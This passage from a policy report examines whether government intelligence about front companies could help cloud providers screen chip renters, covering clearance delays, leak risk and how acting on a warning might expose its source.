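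A company can use purchased intelligence internally as easily as an unclassified warning, and a small provider can subscribe to the same database as Amazon. Such a database would probably identify a front company whose director also sits on the board of a listed military supplier. But these databases contain only what somebody has filed, published or leaked, and Firm X's directors are local citizens with no recorded connection to the laboratory.

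### The industry's case against identity rules

Cloud companies have argued against identity rules by citing the strength of their own methods. In 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make providers verify their foreign customers, and the Biden administration was working on the rule when NSTAC wrote its report. Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, led the study with the chief executive of Broadcom. The committee approved the recommendations unanimously in September 2023, according to The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan*.

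NSTAC concluded that identity checks would probably do little to stop foreign hackers. The most capable ones could pass as Americans or break into an honest customer's account. Rules aimed only at foreigners would give them even more reason to look American. Stricter checks would also increase demand for stolen identities and might lead honest foreign customers to move to Chinese providers such as Alibaba and Huawei.

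The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a thriving criminal trade in stolen cloud logins, often for accounts that their owners no longer use. A hacker who buys one gets around any identity check that the real owner already passed.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made similar objections in April 2024. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* add that providers would have to check business registrations by hand, remotely and in many languages. ITIF wanted to reverse the proposal's approach by broadly exempting providers with good security and placing extra duties on those that don't cooperate.

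NSTAC and ITIF both asked the government to share more in return. NSTAC proposed a working group of providers and officials, run through the JCDC and an NSA center that works with companies. The group would study abuse as it happened, meeting in secret where necessary, and decide what the government could share and whether to act jointly. ITIF asked for more public evidence of how hackers use American cloud services and how the rule would stop them. It also complained that in banking, information flows only from banks to the government, and said cyber threat sharing should go both ways.

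Neither asked for a list of front companies, but their requests show that even the industry's strongest defenders did not think providers could manage alone. NSTAC's main argument for the working group was that each company sees only part of what a hacker does.

The White House was unimpressed, and a senior official told The Record that in most industries "responsible companies understand who their customers are". Mark Montgomery, who had directed a congressional commission on cybersecurity, said the NSTAC report made him worry that it would be hard to tell the cloud industry to do anything. The industry had an interest in the outcome, since experts thought identity checks could cost it billions of dollars. Its arguments may still be right, but that interest is a reason to look for evidence from people who would not have to pay for the checks.

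Michael Daniel, a former Obama administration official, asked whether there might be cheaper ways to find fraudulent accounts. Anthropic now uses one such method. When it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorized resale, it can require the user to prove their identity, and it bans users who fail. Most customers therefore never have to submit documents. But the method works only if the provider first notices something suspicious, and a front company that rents chips may never look suspicious.

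ITIF itself warned that hostile customers would hide behind networks of shell companies. A shell company that can fool an identity check can probably fool a provider's own review too, because both start from the same documents. ITIF also said of providers that how customers use a service for legitimate purposes is "none of their business," so a provider that accepts both arguments can't make up for weak documents by watching usage and has little left to screen with.

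### Who finds the hidden buyers

Published cases give some idea of who catches customers that cloud providers miss. In August 2024, Reuters reviewed more than 50 tender documents from public Chinese databases and found that at least 11 state-linked organizations had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Four of them named Amazon's cloud. They got access through Chinese intermediaries. Shenzhen University, for example, had spent about $28,000 on an Amazon account with access to Nvidia chips that the university could not legally import. The buyers had published the evidence themselves, but Amazon's direct customers were the intermediaries.

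The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. They were taking the data to a data center where their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips. The employer had previously rented through a subsidiary in Singapore, but the data center asked it to use a Malaysian company instead, to attract less attention. The provider could see who the customer was and helped disguise its identity.

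CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reports that both companies have Chinese owners. The reporters worked from records, according to a summary by ChinaTechNews.com (2026). One company's chief executive graduated from a Chinese military university, and the other changed its name after the United States blacklisted its parent. Some of these Chinese-owned companies went on to lease or sell chips to firms in Southeast Asia. A seller could have found the chief executive's military university and the name change with a few hours' research and no informant.

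The same month, Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reported that the two buyers had empty offices and unknown addresses, which suggests that whoever cleared them had not visited them. An investigation had linked the buyers to sanctioned suppliers of China's military.

ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* describes a House committee report in which investigators traced much of the market in access to American models through public code and online shops. Developers had made about 11,000 modified copies of two of the main software tools for rerouting requests. On Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, top listings for access to American models showed 50,000 transactions.

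In all five cases, reporters or other outside investigators made the discovery public, largely without secret intelligence. This suggests that many providers could catch more front companies just by doing better research. But published cases are a biased sample, made up mostly of buyers careless enough for a reporter to find. A provider that refuses a suspicious customer seldom announces it, and an agency that identifies one through an intercept keeps it secret.

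Before the November 2026 chip rule, many of these buyers also had little legal reason to hide. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials were still mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas as late as August. A week before the rule, The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that companies were hurrying to reserve capacity because they expected restrictions. Such rentals can now require a license, so a Chinese company that would once have signed under its own name has a reason to use a front. Providers will probably find their customers harder to identify than these cases suggest.

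### 2,000 false alarms or 32 missed fronts

An example with invented numbers shows what secret intelligence could add. Suppose a large provider has 100,000 business customers, 50 of which are front companies. Officials publish a general warning about how front companies behave, and the provider turns it into an automatic rule. The rule flags 45 of the front companies (90 percent), but it also wrongly flags about 2,000 of the 99,950 honest customers (2 percent).

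Now suppose the provider can instead match its customers against a secret government list. The list names 20 of the 50 fronts, and the matching finds 90 percent of those, or 18. It also wrongly matches 0.05 percent of the other customers, or about 50, mostly because they have similar names.

| | General warning | Secret list |
|---|---|---|
| Front companies flagged | 45 | 18 |
| Honest customers flagged | about 2,000 | about 50 |
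| Share of alarms that are correct | about 2% | about 26% |
| Front companies missed | 5 | 32 |

The general warning finds more than twice as many front companies, but it also flags about 44 honest customers for each one, so the screening team has to investigate every flagged customer instead of refusing them all. At four hours each, the investigations would take about 8,200 hours, which is more than four people's full-time work for a year. A tired reviewer who has just cleared dozens of honest companies in a row may well clear the front company too.

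When the general rule flags a customer, the reviewer must still determine whether that customer is lying about who it works for. This is hard, and even an alert reviewer may not recognize a front company. If the team can identify only a third of the 45 fronts that the rule flags, it will refuse those 15 and accept the other 30 after a careful review.

The secret list produces 68 alarms, which one person could investigate in about seven weeks. Most are still false, so the team shouldn't refuse a customer on a match alone. But the reviewer has an easier question to answer, namely whether the customer is the company on the list. A registration number or a director's date of birth will often settle it, if the government has one and is willing to use it.

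The team may become less careful when the list shows no match. A customer picked at random has a 5 in 10,000 chance of being a front company, and finding no match lowers that only to about 3 in 10,000. The list misses 32 fronts, 30 because no agency knows about them and two because matching is imperfect. A team that stopped asking its own questions after finding no match could easily accept more fronts than it did before it had the list.

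Using both methods works better than using either one. If they make their mistakes independently, the general rule would flag about 29 of the 32 fronts that the list misses. Together they would flag 47, only two more than the rule alone, but the list would also help the team confirm more of them. If the government supplied enough detail, the team could confirm the 18 fronts on the list, along with about a third of the other 29. It would then refuse about 28 fronts, compared with 15 using the rule alone.

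The team could also use the rule to decide which matches to review first. About 16 fronts, and perhaps one honest customer, would both match the list and fit the general warning. The team has good reason to withhold chips from these customers while it checks them.

These results depend heavily on how many names the government has. If agencies knew of only two of the 50 front companies, the list would add very little, and the provider would have to find almost all of them itself. Nobody outside government can say which assumption is closer to the truth. Until the agency intercepts the message, Firm X is one of the 30 fronts that are not on any list. The rule about young companies with large orders would flag it, but a reviewer would spend four hours checking its papers and find them in order.

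## Whether intelligence arrives in time

Firm X's name is useful to a provider only while the provider can still refuse it service. A hacker can open a small account in minutes and abandon the server within a week, but Firm X's order for 4,000 chips takes weeks to negotiate and the lease runs for six months. Even a warning halfway through the lease would deny the laboratory half of the computing it ordered.

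### From the intercept to the provider's decision

The agency first has to collect the message, and the purchasing officer might not mention Firm X until the chips are already running. Analysts then translate the message, work out which company it means and write a report. Next, the agency decides whether it can share the name outside government, and in what form. An official then delivers the name, and the provider decides what to do.

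| Stage | Public figures |
|---|---|
| Collection | None |
| Analysis | None |
| Approval to share | None |
| Delivery to a cleared employee | 197 days on average to get a first Secret clearance, 243 for Top Secret |
| Delivery of an unclassified warning | Real time for automated indicators; usually the same day for CISA's ransomware warnings |
| Provider's decision | None |

Agencies don't seem to publish times for the first three stages, so nobody outside government can calculate the total delay. At the pace of FinCEN's lists for banks, a name that just missed one batch could take four weeks, two waiting for the next batch and two for the search. A provider that negotiated with Firm X for five weeks would get the name in time only if the agency had released it almost immediately.

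### Clearance times

The longest delay with a published figure is the wait for a security clearance. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reports the latest averages from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most background investigations. A company employee's first Top Secret clearance takes 20 days to start, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. For a Secret clearance, the three steps take 21, 59 and 117 days.

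Suppose a provider applies for clearances on the day Firm X asks for its chips, and the negotiations take five weeks. The six-month lease would end around day 217. An employee whose Secret clearance took the average time could read a warning on day 197, about three weeks before the lease ended. A colleague whose Top Secret clearance took the average time could read the full report on day 243, almost a month after the laboratory had finished.

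In June 2026, a DCSA official gave a much more hopeful account of the agency's use of AI, according to *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The "months to hours" claim covers only parts of the vetting process, so it doesn't mean that an applicant now gets a clearance in hours. The official described software that makes "little tiny decisions" and then brings them to a human. The clearance decision that follows an investigation now takes longer than the investigation itself, so even if AI finished every investigation instantly, a Top Secret clearance would still take 146 days at current averages.

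It is hard to tell whether clearances are getting faster. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in the first quarter of the fiscal year, but those figures excluded the slowest tenth of cases. DCSA now averages all cases, so the newer, higher figures don't necessarily mean a slowdown.

Background investigations have become quicker across the government. On the old measure, the time taken fell from 157 days to 67 in three quarters for the highest-risk positions, which include those needing Top Secret clearances, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). That may not last, because the council's *Supplemental Metrics* show that DCSA's backlog grew from 98,000 cases in January to more than 152,000 by the third quarter. DCSA is also waiting for a new computer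 system, which the Defense Department began developing in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2026) describes repeated delays.

A provider can avoid the wait by having its staff cleared before there is any case to discuss. The Department of Homeland Security already does this for people at companies in its sharing programs. It had 1,991 such clearances active in 2024, according to *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the department's inspector general. CISA officials called the number sufficient, but it covers many industries besides cloud computing, and the programs are about cyber threats, so few of the holders are likely to screen customers.

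In urgent cases, the FBI can give someone at a company faster, short-term access to classified information after an abbreviated background check. This would suit Firm X's case well, though the FBI doesn't appear to publish how long the check takes. The bureau authorized only 12 ordinary clearances for sharing cyber threats in 2023 and 19 in 2024, and seven of the 19 were still under investigation when auditors counted them.

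### What auditors found about speed

Those FBI figures come from the Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which covers six departments and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Inspectors general judged that agencies had shared indicators in good time in 2023 and 2024, except for the Commerce Department, which shared them only when required and sent none to companies. The audit examined Commerce's network security office, not BIS, the bureau that enforces the chip controls, but the result suggests that the department has little practice in this kind of sharing.

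The favorable verdict on the other agencies is weak evidence about secret intelligence. For CISA, the auditors checked 34 unclassified indicators. They don't report how long any of these had been secret beforehand, and the sample could not have included a name that an agency never released.

Automated Indicator Sharing, CISA's real-time feed, is fast but has few users. It had 304 participants in 2020 and 105 in 2024, of which 87 were outside the federal government. The number of indicators rose from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024, but DHS OIG found that a single company had supplied most of them. The company added over 4 million indicators to the public collection and over 4 million to the federal one, probably the same indicators counted twice. Without that company, the public collection would have held roughly 550,000, hardly more than the year before.

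Officials said that companies receiving the feed could cope with the volume but had trouble picking out the indicators relevant to their own industry. A cloud provider looking for servers rented for attacks would want a much smaller and better sorted list.

According to the audits, CISA shut down Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, the program that let accredited companies use classified indicators to block threats, in December 2023. In the program's last year, CISA used it to share 2,315 classified indicators with a small number of critical infrastructure partners. CISA decided that classified indicators required more technology and staff than their likely successes justified, and it shared none in 2024. Of the seven bodies in the joint audit, only the Justice Department still shared classified indicators with companies that year.

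This weakens the case for sending classified names to providers automatically, but it doesn't settle the question. A front company's name could be far more useful than a typical malicious domain, which the hacker may have abandoned before the classified system delivers it.

*How good is the government at threat information sharing* (C4ISRNET, 2019) summarized an earlier joint report in which inspectors general named classification levels as a barrier to sharing. When auditors asked CISA again about classification for the 2025 review, officials said it caused no difficulties for Automated Indicator Sharing because the feed carries nothing classified. An unclassified feed avoids the delay for indicators, but it doesn't help when a name can come only from a secret source.

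### Warnings before ransomware attacks

CISA has shown that it can warn companies quickly when it doesn't have to protect a secret. Since late 2022, it has told organizations when criminals have entered their networks and are preparing to use ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. It sent more than 1,200 of these warnings in 2023 and more than 2,100 in 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive. By August 2025 the total had reached 4,300.

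DeGrazia explains in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You* that CISA could notify a victim in less than an hour and usually did so on the day it got the tip. Even that is sometimes too slow, since attackers can take control of a network eight or nine minutes after getting in. The agency estimates that its notification program has prevented more than $9 billion in damage, or about $2 million per warning. The estimate depends on guesses about attacks that never happened, but the savings would be large even if it were several times too high.

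Most of the tips came from security researchers and companies, who gave them to CISA to pass on, so CISA had no intercept to protect and did not need another agency's permission. The people it called also had a strong reason to act, because the criminals were in their own networks. Even so, some suspected a scam. A sales manager told by phone to turn away a customer worth tens of millions of dollars would have more reason to doubt the call.

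One CISA employee, David Stern, sent all of these warnings. In late 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ordered him to take a Federal Emergency Management Agency job in Boston or leave, and he resigned on December 19. CISA told Cybersecurity Dive that the program "has not stopped", and one person familiar with it said the agency was preparing several people to take over. Others doubted that the researchers who had trusted Stern would send their tips to someone new. A similar service for front companies would depend just as much on personal trust, because an intelligence officer has to believe that whoever receives a name will use it carefully.

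### The delay before the September 2026 advisory

The government's public advisory about distillation took much longer. The NSA, CISA and FBI published it on September 8, 2026, at least 20 months after the start of DeepSeek's campaign, which they dated to "at least late 2024". Anthropic had published its own account on February 23, 197 days before the advisory. OpenAI and Google also said in February that they had been targets, according to Lawfare. The advisory came 138 days after the White House promised, on April 23, to share information with AI companies.

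Some of the information was much more recent. The NSA, CISA and FBI dated StepFun's activity to between late 2025 and early 2026, and wrote that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. The report therefore could not have been complete in 2024. The agencies may have kept adding companies to it, which makes an advisory more useful but delays the release of names that are ready first.

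These dates show only how long the public waited. Officials may have warned Anthropic, OpenAI or a cloud provider privately months earlier. The agencies also haven't said when they first learned of each campaign. If most of their evidence came from the companies, the 197 days include the time information took to travel from industry to government and back.

It is also hard to say how much harm the delay did. Alibaba did most of its copying of Claude between the White House memorandum and the advisory, but Anthropic had found that campaign by June, so it would have learned little from an earlier advisory. The companies that resold access to Claude, or hosted the proxies, might have found an earlier advisory more useful.

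An advisory from three agencies is probably the slowest way to share a name, since each agency has to agree on every sentence. An official with permission to use Firm X's name could call the provider, so the advisory's timeline is a poor guide to how long a private warning would take. It does show that a small provider outside any private channel may wait well over a year.

### Fewer staff and an expiring law

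The offices that might make such calls have lost many people. CISA has lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025. The JCDC, its partnership with companies, went from more than 100 support contractors to 10 in July 2025, after a contract with the consulting firm ICF ran out. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the unit had few employees of its own and relied on contractors to arrange meetings, write memos and help manage relations with other agencies. The help with other agencies would matter most for Firm X, because the firm's name would come from an agency outside CISA.

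The immediate cause was a delay in approval rather than a shortage of money. Kristi Noem, then the Secretary of Homeland Security, had required nearly every contract in the department to get her office's approval, and her office didn't approve the ICF extension in time. One person said more than a thousand similar requests were waiting.

The White House has since asked for deeper cuts, which Congress doesn't have to approve. Its 2027 budget request would cut $386 million and 867 positions from CISA, leaving it with 2,865 employees, according to Cybersecurity Dive. About 300 of those positions were already vacant. The request would cut roughly $29 million from the JCDC and a related project, an amount CISA says it can save through more efficient contracts. It would also close the division that handles much of the agency's outreach.

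Companies have also had to track whether CISA 2015, which protects them from some lawsuits when they share indicators, is still in force. The law first expired on September 30, 2025. Congress has revived it several times for short periods, and Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts two gaps in its protection. It was due to expire again on September 30, 2026, but a stopgap funding bill extended it to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). In November, banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to extend the protections through 2035 as part of the annual defense bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

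A long renewal has support in both parties. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked it because he wants the law to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) suggested that a Democratic majority could negotiate a version that takes account of AI. Democrats won the Senate in November, so Paul will lose the chair in January.

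The law's uncertain status seems to have done only modest damage so far. Michael Daniel, the former Obama administration official, leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange threat intelligence. He told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have deterred organizations that were thinking of starting. He noticed a bigger effect from cuts at CISA, which now sends fewer alerts. Daniel would also like Congress to add distillation attacks to the law's definitions. That would help AI companies share information about suspicious accounts, but a permanent law with his additions would still not clearly cover Firm X.

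### Delays from secrecy itself

More money would shorten some of these delays. DCSA could hire more people to decide clearance cases, now the longest part of the process, and CISA could assign several people to a job it once left to one. Congress could also require agencies to clear provider staff in advance, so that nobody had to wait 243 days for a clearance after a name turned up.

The time an agency takes to approve a warning is harder to reduce. More analysts could search public records for Firm X faster. But if they find nothing, the agency's safest choice is to wait until more people know the name, because a leak could then have come from any of them. The chips keep running during that wait, so the name becomes less useful to the provider the longer it lasts.

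Congress could set a deadline for the decision, perhaps ten days, but officials might just refuse sooner. The deadline would work better if a refusal went automatically to someone responsible for both intelligence and export controls, such as a senior official at the National Security Council. Ten days would be fast enough for Firm X, but too slow for a hacker's rented server.

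## Whether intelligence stays secret once a provider acts on it

Even if Firm X's name reaches the right provider in time, the agency can lose its access to the laboratory's mail in two ways. The name could leak from the provider through a spy, a careless employee or a badly protected server. Or the provider could keep the name secret but treat Firm X in a way that lets the laboratory work out that it has been discovered. Background checks and better passwords reduce only the first risk.

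### The no-fly list on an airline's server

In January 2023, a Swiss hacker using Shodan, a search engine for computers exposed to the internet, found a test server belonging to CommuteAir, a regional airline in Ohio. The server held a copy of the US no-fly list with about 1.5 million entries, according to Fortune's *TSA’s no-fly list was exposed by a hacker* (2023). The hacker said that taking over the airline's systems had required "pretty much no skill". The Washington Times (2023) reported that the airline blamed an unchanged default password.

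SC Media's *Over 1.5 million records exposed by compromised TSA no-fly list* noted that the list covered fewer than 1.5 million people because it contained duplicates and aliases. The Russian arms dealer Viktor Bout reportedly appeared with 16 aliases. Someone in his position who read the list would learn which of his false names the government knew, and so which ones he could still use. Similarly, a laboratory that read a leaked list of front companies would learn which of its own fronts were known and which it could still use.

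The copy dated from 2019, about nine years after TSA finished taking over the matching from airlines, and it is unclear why CommuteAir still had one. TSA ordered all carriers to review their systems, according to The Record's *TSA issues security directive to airports, carriers after 'no-fly' list leak*. That was sensible, but it could not recover copies already taken. Schneier (2023), in *No-Fly List Exposed*, argued that every major government that wanted the list must have had it already, because TSA used to give it to every airline. He offered no evidence, but he is probably right, since the hacker needed less than a day to get the list and a foreign intelligence service would not have told the airline it had done the same.

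### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft gives selected security companies details of flaws in its software before it releases the fixes, so that they can protect their customers sooner. A dishonest partner could use the same details to attack before the fixes are released.

In July 2025, hackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into more than 400 organizations, including the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed Chinese state-sponsored hackers for at least some of the attacks, and Beijing denied involvement. Satter reports in *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* that Microsoft told its partners about the flaws on June 24, July 3 and July 7, and saw the first attempts to exploit them on July 7. Microsoft released a fix the next day, ProPublica reported.

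The timing led some experts to suspect a partner. Microsoft investigated, but a spokesman would not discuss the findings and told reporters only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause", according to Claims Journal (2025). The public evidence supports only a suspicion, since hackers can also find flaws by themselves. That kind of uncertainty would harm an intelligence agency. If it suspected that Firm X's name had leaked but couldn't prove it, it would have to wonder whether the laboratory was now writing its messages knowing that the agency would read them.

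An earlier leak is better established. Microsoft announced in *MAPP Update* (2012) that it had removed a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech, from the program for breaking its nondisclosure agreement. In 2021, Microsoft suspected at least two more Chinese partners of leaking flaws in its email servers, but it kept the program going. That was reasonable for software flaws, because a leak does limited harm once customers install the repair, but the agency can't repair a leaked intercept that way.

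Since July 2025, Microsoft has withheld sample attack code from partners in countries that make them report software flaws to the government. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws within 48 hours, so an honest employee of a Chinese partner might pass on a secret by obeying the law. Microsoft now gives partners under such laws general information six hours before it releases its monthly security updates. Other partners get 24 hours' notice, or five days' if they have a good record.

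A government could sort cloud providers in a similar way, by who owns them and where their staff work. It would have to consider staff outside the screening team too. Microsoft used engineers in China to support the Defense Department's cloud systems until ProPublica reported on the arrangement in 2025. A provider whose customer database is maintained from abroad might expose a name even if its cleared staff told no one.

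### Spies at the recipients' doors

Foreign spies already target the companies that would receive this intelligence. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). In its December statement about foreign services, the NSA described the people at AI companies as targets, along with the companies' models and research (reported by Lotz).

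On November 18, 2026, federal prosecutors announced charges against Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian accused of spying on employees of the defense technology company Palantir. *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley*, an opinion article (Durns, 2026), describes the allegations. D'iu allegedly followed one employee for nearly 30 miles and tried to photograph screens in coffee shops. The FBI says it found a notebook with ten handwritten employee addresses and notes on the employees' strengths and weaknesses. If the charges are true, someone was choosing which employees to approach. A member of a cloud provider's screening team who attends secret briefings would also be an attractive target.

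Some operatives try to get jobs at cloud providers rather than become customers. Nextgov reported in December 2026 that Amazon, the largest cloud provider, had flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs.

AI companies are spending money on counterintelligence. Anthropic hired 33 people for this work in the first ten and a half months of 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to Ma (2026) in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*. A cloud company with 40 employees can't hire on that scale. Military investigators say they help companies guard against spies, but DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage* that some executives consider the help one-sided.

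### The breach of an unclassified CIA system

Removing the sources from a warning limits the damage if the warning leaks, but also moves it onto networks that are easier to attack. In November 2026, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence discovered a breach of a system they use to analyze news, satellite images and other material that anyone can read or buy. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) cites a source who said the hackers had not reached any classified information. *An Unclassified CIA System Was Breached in a Cyberattack, AP Source Says* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it was not clear who the hackers were or what they had taken.

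Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that the raw material in such a system is not secret, but that an adversary would value seeing what analysts search for. Analysts looking for public evidence to use in place of the intercept would search business registries and customs data for Firm X, an obscure five-month-old company. If hackers were watching the system they used, the searches alone could reveal the agency's interest before any provider had heard the company's name. There is no sign that anything like this happened in November, but an agency choosing between a secret briefing and an unclassified warning has to allow for the possibility.

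### 20 people or 500

Suppose each person who knows Firm X's name has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, whether by selling it, talking too much or losing a laptop. The rate is invented, since agencies don't seem to publish a real one. The chance that one person keeps the secret that year is 0.995, and the chance that everyone does is 0.995 raised to the power of the number of people who know it.

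| People who know the name | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 4 | about 2% |
| 20 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 39% |
| 500 | about 92% |

The cleared group at a single provider could be four people. An unclassified email to 50 providers, with ten readers at each, would reach 500 people.

The calculation assumes that one person's chance of leaking doesn't depend on anyone else's, which is not quite true of colleagues who share a network. If the only danger were a break-in that exposed all ten readers at a company together, there would be 50 separate risks instead of 500, and at the same rate the chance of a leak would fall to about 22 percent. But a spy can look for the weakest recipient, so one badly protected company may add more risk than ten well-protected ones. The result also depends on the assumed rate. At 0.1 percent a year, telling 500 people would carry a risk of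 about 39 percent.

The risk of a leak grows with time as well as with the number of people who know the name. Twenty people who know it for five years create the same 39 percent risk as 100 people who know it for one. The lease lasts six months, but the agency may hope to read the laboratory's mail for years, and employees who change jobs will still know the name.

Limiting access reduces the number of names lost, even when many people are involved. Suppose 500 people can each read a full list of 25 front companies, and there is a 92 percent chance that the list leaks within a year. The agency should then expect to lose about 23 names on average. If each person sees only one name, 20 people know each name and the expected loss falls to two or three, although the chance that at least one name leaks is still 92 percent. But the agency can't easily choose the right 20 people for a particular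 company without knowing which provider has its application.

### How a refusal can expose the source

A provider can expose intelligence by acting on it, even if nobody leaks anything. Suppose the provider has approved Firm X's papers, taken its deposit and agreed on a start date, and then cancels the order without giving a reason. The laboratory's purchasing officer will want to know why, since Firm X's papers have not changed and no newspaper has written about the firm. The provider may have had a better offer or legal concerns, but the officer also has to consider that someone has discovered who the real buyer is. Perhaps only five people at the laboratory have ever seen the firm's name, so he would have few suspects.

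How much the laboratory can learn from a refusal depends on how often providers refuse honest customers. Suppose the laboratory initially puts the chance that someone has discovered Firm X at 5 percent, and providers turn down 10 percent of honest-looking young companies without explanation. Out of 1,000 such firms, 50 would have been discovered, and providers would refuse all of them. They would also refuse 95 of the other 950. Of the 145 refused firms, 50 would have been discovered, so a refusal raises the chance that someone has discovered Firm X from 5 percent to about 34 percent. If a second provider independently refuses it, the chance rises to about 84 percent.

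If providers normally turned down 40 percent of such applicants, one refusal would raise the laboratory's estimate only to about 12 percent, and two would raise it to about 25 percent. Strict ordinary screening therefore makes it safer to act on secret intelligence, because a refusal is less surprising, but it would also mean that providers turn away four in ten honest startups.

The risk of exposing the intelligence also depends on when the provider acts. Refusing a customer in the first week looks like caution, but cutting one off in the third month of a lease, when it has paid every bill, is much harder to explain. Acting on a warning is therefore riskiest when the warning arrives halfway through the lease.

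The laboratory can react on suspicion alone. Within a few days it can move its messages to another channel and register Firm Y, and the agency would then have no way to learn Firm Y's name. The laboratory may also question the five people who knew. The purchasing officer could go to prison as a traitor even though he never knowingly told anyone anything.

### Quieter responses

The provider can do several things that reveal less than a sudden refusal. The least conspicuous is to ask for more documents, which a young company placing a large order should expect. The provider has to ask only what it would ask any customer, because a question about military laboratories would reveal as much as a refusal. If Firm X withdraws because the questions are too awkward, the laboratory will probably blame its own paperwork, which is the best result for the agency. If Firm X answers well, the provider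 has gained a week or two but still has to decide whether to accept the order.

A delay is also easy to believe, because AI chips are scarce. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, 4,000 idle chips would cost the provider about $1.7 million a week, though in a busy market it could rent them to somebody else. But if the provider tells Firm X that it has no capacity when it does, it is lying to a customer, and its sales staff would have to lie too. Firm X may also go to a competitor, and the agency would then have to find it again.

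The provider could instead refuse on grounds that have nothing to do with the intelligence. It might have a published rule that companies less than a year old can't rent more than 1,000 chips without audited accounts. Firm X and every similar applicant would fail that test, so the laboratory would learn very little from the refusal. The rule has to exist before the provider receives the name, and the provider has to apply it even to customers it would like to keep. A rule written the week after a secret briefing and used only once would look like a pretext to the laboratory, and quite possibly to a court.

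The last possibility is to let Firm X have its chips while the agency watches. The laboratory suspects nothing and keeps using the channel. The agency might learn what the laboratory wants the model for, who else works on it and which other front companies it uses. It would also avoid losing a source over one cloud contract. The drawback is that a hostile military gets its model. Starting Firm X on 500 chips would reduce that harm, because the same work would take eight times as long.

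### Who pays when the customer stays

The agency gets most of the benefit from watching a customer, while the provider takes most of the risk. A provider that knows who is behind Firm X may need an export license under the November 2026 chip rule, and a request from an intelligence agency does not count as one. BIS could issue the license quietly, but the agency would first have to tell BIS about Firm X, which the agency may not want to do.

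The provider's reputation is harder to protect. If a journalist discovered two years later that an American company had trained a model for a foreign military, the company couldn't reply that officials had asked it to. The request would be classified, and the only copy might be in a government safe. Customers and shareholders would conclude that it had either missed an obvious front company or ignored the signs for the money.

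The recent scandal at Nvidia gives some idea of the harm that exposing such intelligence could do. *Nvidia Chief Seen As Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that American spy agencies had been examining whether a top executive at a data center company in Singapore was steering Nvidia chips to China. The company, Megaspeed, was a large chip buyer whose purchases had already attracted suspicion. *Suspected Chinese intelligence asset gained access to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (Revell, 2026) reports that a suspected Chinese intelligence asset who worked at Megaspeed met Huang several times while under American surveillance.

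In *Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence*, Deeks and Eichensehr (2026) write that Huang resigned over allegations about his relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, that Nvidia's board restored him at President Trump's urging, and that the affair opened the way to tighter export controls. They treat Nvidia as unaware of the espionage. A provider that agreed to keep a suspect customer would have known of the suspicions, so its position would be worse if the story came out.

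A careful provider would ask for protection before agreeing to anything. It could insist on a written request from a named official, a license or a formal statement from BIS that it didn't need one, and a promise that the government would pay its legal costs. In 2008, Congress gave telephone companies immunity from lawsuits over their help with warrantless surveillance, but only after customers had sued them, so providers would reasonably prefer to have immunity before they help.

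If the government matches customers itself, the agency can avoid some of these problems by letting the order through without telling the provider. This protects the provider legally, because it knows nothing it would have to hide. It is less fair to the provider when it comes to reputation, since the public will blame it whether or not it knew, and it never had a choice.

### The four approaches compared

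| Approach | Risk of a leak from the company | Risk that the company's action exposes the source |
|---|---|---|
| Brief cleared staff | Low for one small group; higher if the agency has to brief every large provider to find the right one | High if the company refuses suddenly, but the agency can explain the danger and agree on a quieter response |
| Share a warning without sources | High if it names Firm X, because hundreds of people may read it; almost none if it names nobody | High if it names Firm X, because several providers may refuse the firm at once and the agency can't control how; low if it names nobody |
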